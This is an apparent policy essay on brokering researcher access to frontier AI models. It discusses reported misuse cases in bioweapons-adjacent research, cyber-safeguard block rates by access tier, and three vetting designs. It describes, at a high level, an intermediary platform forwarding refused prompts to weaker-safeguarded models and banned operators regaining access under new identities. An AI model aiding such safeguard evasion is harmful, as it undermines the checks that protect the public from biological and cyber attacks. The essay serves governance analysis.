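In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological research that it considered dangerous (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*). In one, a user asked Claude to help prepare a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but the work was linked to a military research institute. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning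 experiments on bird flu. Anthropic acknowledged that both kinds of research have legitimate uses. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't judge how dangerous the people involved were.

Checks on the person and the project therefore matter even more for models than for records. Checks on exports still protect the developer's secrets, such as activations, but they come too late to stop a researcher from learning something dangerous. A broker has to monitor the work as it happens and block some requests.

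One approval can also unlock a great deal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Anthropic ran the test with the safeguards set for different levels of access:

| Access | Attempts with a block | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 50 of 50, at the first prompt | 0 |
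| Verified defenders | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Verified teams that simulate attacks | 0 of 50 | 34 |

A benchmark is easier to attack than a well-defended company, and Anthropic tested its own product. Still, if a broker wrongly approved an attacker for the third level, the attacker's success rate on the benchmark would rise from zero to 68 per cent.

The chikungunya case also involved a kind of automated applicant shopping, because the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that passed the prompts Claude rejected to other models with weaker safeguards. A broker that covers two or three developers can't prevent this, however well it vets people.

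### The model stays on the developer's servers

Researchers who only send questions to a model need a login but not an enclave. The developer runs the model and keeps the weights, so the broker may not host anything.

This weakens one argument for a single broker. Much of a broker's fixed cost is its enclave, and a broker without one needs far fewer applications to cover its costs. An accreditor could also inspect brokers according to what they store, since an institute that only reviews applications doesn't need the same security as one that keeps saved activations.

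But the developer then also holds the logs, so a broker cannot notice that two of its researchers have each asked for half of an attack unless the developer shares the logs. The logs also let the developer read the unpublished work of scientists who may be about to criticise it.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it built for business customers, could help with both problems. *Made with Fable 5.1* describes how the customer's data stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic can still detect misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. A broker could hold its researchers' logs in the same way, but it would need staff who can recognise a dangerous exchange. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

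Deeper access is harder to provide remotely. Charnock and colleagues describe three ways to do it:

- **A research interface.** The researcher sends commands to the developer's servers, which run the analysis and return the results without giving her the weights. Marta Ruiz could send her probe and get back only its accuracy scores, so there would be no raw activations to export. The developer would see her probe, though.
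- **A secure enclave shared by both sides.** The model and the researcher's material meet in a protected environment that neither side can inspect freely. This suits a hospital that wants to test a model on patient records, because the hospital and the developer both have something to hide.
- **A zero-knowledge proof.** This is a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to prove that a test score came from the model it named, or that its training data had a certain property.

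Charnock and colleagues don't think enclaves and proofs are ready for wide use yet, so a research interface is the most practical of the three today. None of these methods prevents harm from a dangerous answer, because the researcher has to see the answers to do her work.

### Models change faster than permits

Old records usually become more useful as new years are added, but a model can fall behind within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one index of capability. GPT-4 led this index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Since it lost the lead in February 2024, the leading model has changed 17 times, and the median time in first place has been about seven weeks.

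The exact figure depends on how Epoch builds the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the index now includes seven recently added tests, and Globaia, which charts the index, notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates it. Some short leads may therefore disappear in a later version.

A model can be replaced almost as soon as a researcher gets a permit to use it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. A researcher who applied for Fable 5 on the first day and waited 82 days, Findata's median in 2024, would have been approved on 30 August, two days before Fable 5.1 came out.

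Many scientific questions don't need the strongest model, so older models remain useful. But other researchers can repeat a study only if they can use the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after its successor is released. Archives preserve records for decades, whereas a developer can retire a model whenever keeping it is no longer worth the cost. A broker should get the developer to promise that the approved version will stay available for, say, a year after the study ends.

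A broker can also complete slow approvals in advance. In Britain, researchers keep their accreditation from one project to the next, and a broker for AI models could likewise approve researchers before they choose a model. It could then approve a project for a class of models, including successors unless they fall into a higher risk category.

Anthropic has taken a step in this direction. On its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, it invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several named models and on future ones. Members of an older programme, Project Glasswing, can move to the highest level of cyber access without a new review, but only for models they already use.

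### Three combined designs

A country can combine a single broker with a federation by centralising only the jobs for which a central body has a clear advantage.

#### One form and identity check, many hosts

In this design the centre establishes who the researcher is, and the hosts decide what she may do.

1. The researcher fills in one form. A central office checks her identity, employer and funding and gives her a permanent number.
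2. She chooses a host, such as a university or an institute, that has the right expertise and equipment.
3. The host reviews the project and takes the decision.
4. If it approves, the host arranges access with the developer, monitors her work and checks what she exports.
5. When she changes jobs or another host suspends her, the office updates her file for every host.

Researchers save time on paperwork, and one person can't easily apply under several names. But researchers can still take a refused project from host to host. Separating the identity check from the scientific review can also hide a problem. In the chikungunya case, a clerk might have confirmed that the researchers existed, while a virologist might have found the science sound. Only someone who knew about both the military institute and the plan would have had reason to worry, so the host should see the whole file.

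#### Central decisions for the most dangerous access

This design divides requests by how much harm the access could do.

1. The accreditor lists the kinds of access that need central approval, such as biology work with a model that refuses fewer requests.
2. The researcher applies to an accredited broker, which checks her and decides on any request that isn't on the list.
3. For a listed request, the broker sends her file and its opinion to a central panel. Two specialists vote, and a third decides if they disagree.
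4. While she waits, the broker can give her ordinary access.
5. The developer unlocks the listed kinds of access only for accounts that the panel has approved.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already divides access in this way, according to Help Net Security. The company aims to respond within days to security teams that protect their own systems. Teams that simulate attacks may wait weeks, but those that qualify get the lower level of access in the meantime. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant from the few organisations that test systems such as power grids and flight software. All these decisions stay with the developer, so the programme is a model for the levels of access but not for independent brokers.

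The earlier arithmetic on wrong approvals shows the advantage. This example assumes the same error rates and the same 1,000 applicants, ten of them malicious. It also assumes that 100 applicants, including eight of the malicious ones, want restricted access.

| Design | Genuine applicants admitted (of 990) | Malicious applicants given restricted access (of 8) | Malicious applicants given ordinary access (of 2) | Reviews |
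|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single broker | 792 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1,000 |
| Federation of three brokers | 982 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 1,257 |
| Central panel for restricted access, three brokers for the rest | 973 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 1,349 |

The combined design admits nine fewer genuine researchers than the federation and gives restricted access to about one-fiftieth as many malicious ones. A single broker could use the same three-person panel for restricted requests, but it would admit only 801 genuine researchers unless it also gave refused applicants a second review. These numbers are based on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently.

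The design depends on the list. A dishonest applicant will describe his project as harmless, so the list should refer to technical settings that the developer controls. A false description will then get him only the ordinary model. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common access levels. The list needs similar agreement, or "restricted" will mean different things at Anthropic and OpenAI. Even a good list has gaps. The bird flu researcher, for example, had no access to Anthropic's more capable models and did the work with weaker ones.

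#### Accredited brokers with central checks

The third option leaves all the decisions with the brokers and has the accreditor look for mistakes.

1. Each broker vets its own applicants and approves or refuses their projects.
2. It enters every decision and the reason in a central register, where the next broker can treat an earlier refusal as a warning.
3. Every three months, the accreditor has new reviewers decide a sample of finished files again.
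4. Refused applicants can appeal to a central panel, which publishes its rulings as guidance.
5. If the samples show that a broker is careless, the accreditor inspects it and may remove it. Its researchers move to other brokers with their files.

This design keeps most of the federation's speed and backup, but it catches mistakes late. A sample of approvals checked in March may show that a broker approved the wrong person in January. That may be soon enough to stop the person from publishing confidential statistics, but they will already have read the model's answers. Checking approvals centrally after the fact therefore suits projects where the likely harm is slow or reversible.

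A register also needs reliable identities. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the chikungunya case, the operator regained access with new identities and kept using resellers. This is much harder if brokers check passports and employers, and the central identity office from the first design could do that checking for all of them.

### One application in three systems

Hanna Wiese, a fictional biosecurity researcher in Hamburg, wants to know whether beginners learn more about growing a dangerous virus from a frontier model than from textbooks. She has 300 questions, two assistants and three months. The public version's safeguards would interfere with the test. Claude Fable 5, for instance, passed dual-use virology questions to the less capable Opus 5, according to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*. Wiese needs a version with fewer refusals. Anthropic offered a version of its September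 model with safeguards adapted to the life sciences, but at first only to organisations in the United States.

Suppose the law requires developers to honour a broker's approval, although they can suspend an account in an emergency. Wiese's institute must also authorise the project, whichever design her country uses.

Under a single broker, officials check Wiese and her assistants. The broker's biology reviewers remove 40 questions whose answers would amount to a recipe, and approve the rest. If they had refused her request, she could only have appealed.

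Under a federation, she applies to a broker in Berlin, which accepts her credentials but refuses the project because it has no virologist on staff and doesn't want to take the risk. She then applies to a broker in Stockholm that specialises in biosecurity. It checks her credentials again, removes the same 40 questions and approves the study. These two extra decisions allowed a good project to go ahead, but a malicious applicant could also have tried a second broker after being refused.

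The combined design in this example has a central panel for restricted access and a shared register for everything else. The Berlin broker checks Wiese and her assistants and sends the file to the panel with a note that it has no virologist. While she waits, the broker gives her the ordinary model, and she uses it to test her method with questions about harmless bacteria. The panel approves 260 questions by two votes to one.

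| | Single broker | Federation | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Three: institute, person, project | Five: institute, then person and project at each of two brokers | Three: institute, person (Berlin), project (panel) |
| Refusals that would stop her | Institute; broker, unless an appeal succeeds | Institute; all suitable brokers | Institute; panel, unless an appeal succeeds; all brokers, on the check of her person |
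| Who can suspend her | Broker, developer | Stockholm, developer; the accreditor can also suspend Stockholm | Berlin, panel, developer |
| If her broker closes | Her study stops, and nobody can approve new ones | She has to find another broker with a virologist | Another broker takes over, and the panel's approval remains valid |
| If the central body closes | The same, since the broker is the central body | Brokers carry on without inspections | No new restricted projects; hers continues under Berlin's supervision |

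The combined design needs no more decisions than the single broker and copes better with a closure, but more bodies can stop the researcher's work. If each body independently and wrongly suspended 3 per cent of projects, the chance of a wrongful suspension would be 5.9 per cent with two bodies and 8.7 per cent with three. One panel should hear appeals against all suspensions, including those by the developer. Withdrawal of the model would end the study under all three designs.

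### Objections to combining the designs

#### Blurred responsibility

Suppose that one of Wiese's assistants uses the model to plan an attack. Berlin says that the panel approved the project, the panel says that Berlin vetted the assistants, and the institute says that it only authorised a study. The developer had the logs and didn't act. Many of the academic access programmes that Lavinda studied are also vague about who is responsible for misuse.

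Delegation can make this worse. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the company verifies the head of a laboratory, who can then add its researchers to the plan. That is sensible for an ordinary subscription, but for a model with fewer refusals it would leave the vetting of researchers to someone who needs their help.

To fix this, each of the broker's six jobs should go to one named body that answers for mistakes in that job. Berlin would be responsible for the assistants because it vetted them. Hurel and colleagues take a similar approach to security measures, assigning each to the developer, the evaluator or both. "Both" is sometimes accurate, but after an accident the two would again argue over who was responsible. Written rules also can't cover cases nobody foresaw, so the accreditor would have to investigate serious incidents itself, with access to everyone's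 files.

#### Double review

Combined designs tend to add reviews. If the broker, the panel, the institute and the developer each judge Wiese's questions, any one of them can reject a good project. Joint reviews also slowed the American statistical agencies.

Each question therefore needs one decision-maker whose answer the others accept. Berlin would give an opinion on the project but couldn't refuse to forward it. The institute would check its own staff, insurance and laboratories, and leave the 300 questions to the panel. In Britain the data environments check applications before the statistics panel sees them, and the panel has still become faster, so a preliminary check doesn't have to slow approval. It is harder to make universities accept a broker's decision, because they are legally responsible for their employees whatever the broker decides.

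#### A centre that grows into a single broker

The officials who run the central panel would fear blame for a wrong approval, which would give them a reason to lengthen the list. Better models could also send more applications to the panel, even if the officials changed nothing. If a tenth of applications needed central approval and that share grew by half each year, the panel would be deciding more than half of them after four years. By then the brokers would have lost much of their work and some of their expertise, and it would be hard to give the decisions back to them.

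Safeguards can loosen as well as tighten. In September 2026 Anthropic began to let customers use its public model to find software vulnerabilities, and it reported 60 per cent fewer false alarms from its cyber safeguards. But a public panel lacks a company's commercial incentive to loosen safeguards, because it doesn't lose customers when it blocks harmless work.

The law could limit the panel's growth by making every entry on its list expire after a year unless the accreditor renewed it and published reasons for doing so. An outside body could also report how many applications the panel decides and how many good ones it refuses. Finland went further by letting applicants who need records from several public bodies bypass Findata. A country could not safely do the same for the most dangerous models, because the panel exists to stop applicants from finding another way in. The panel's growth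 may be justified if models keep getting more dangerous, but the accreditor would still have to defend it each year.
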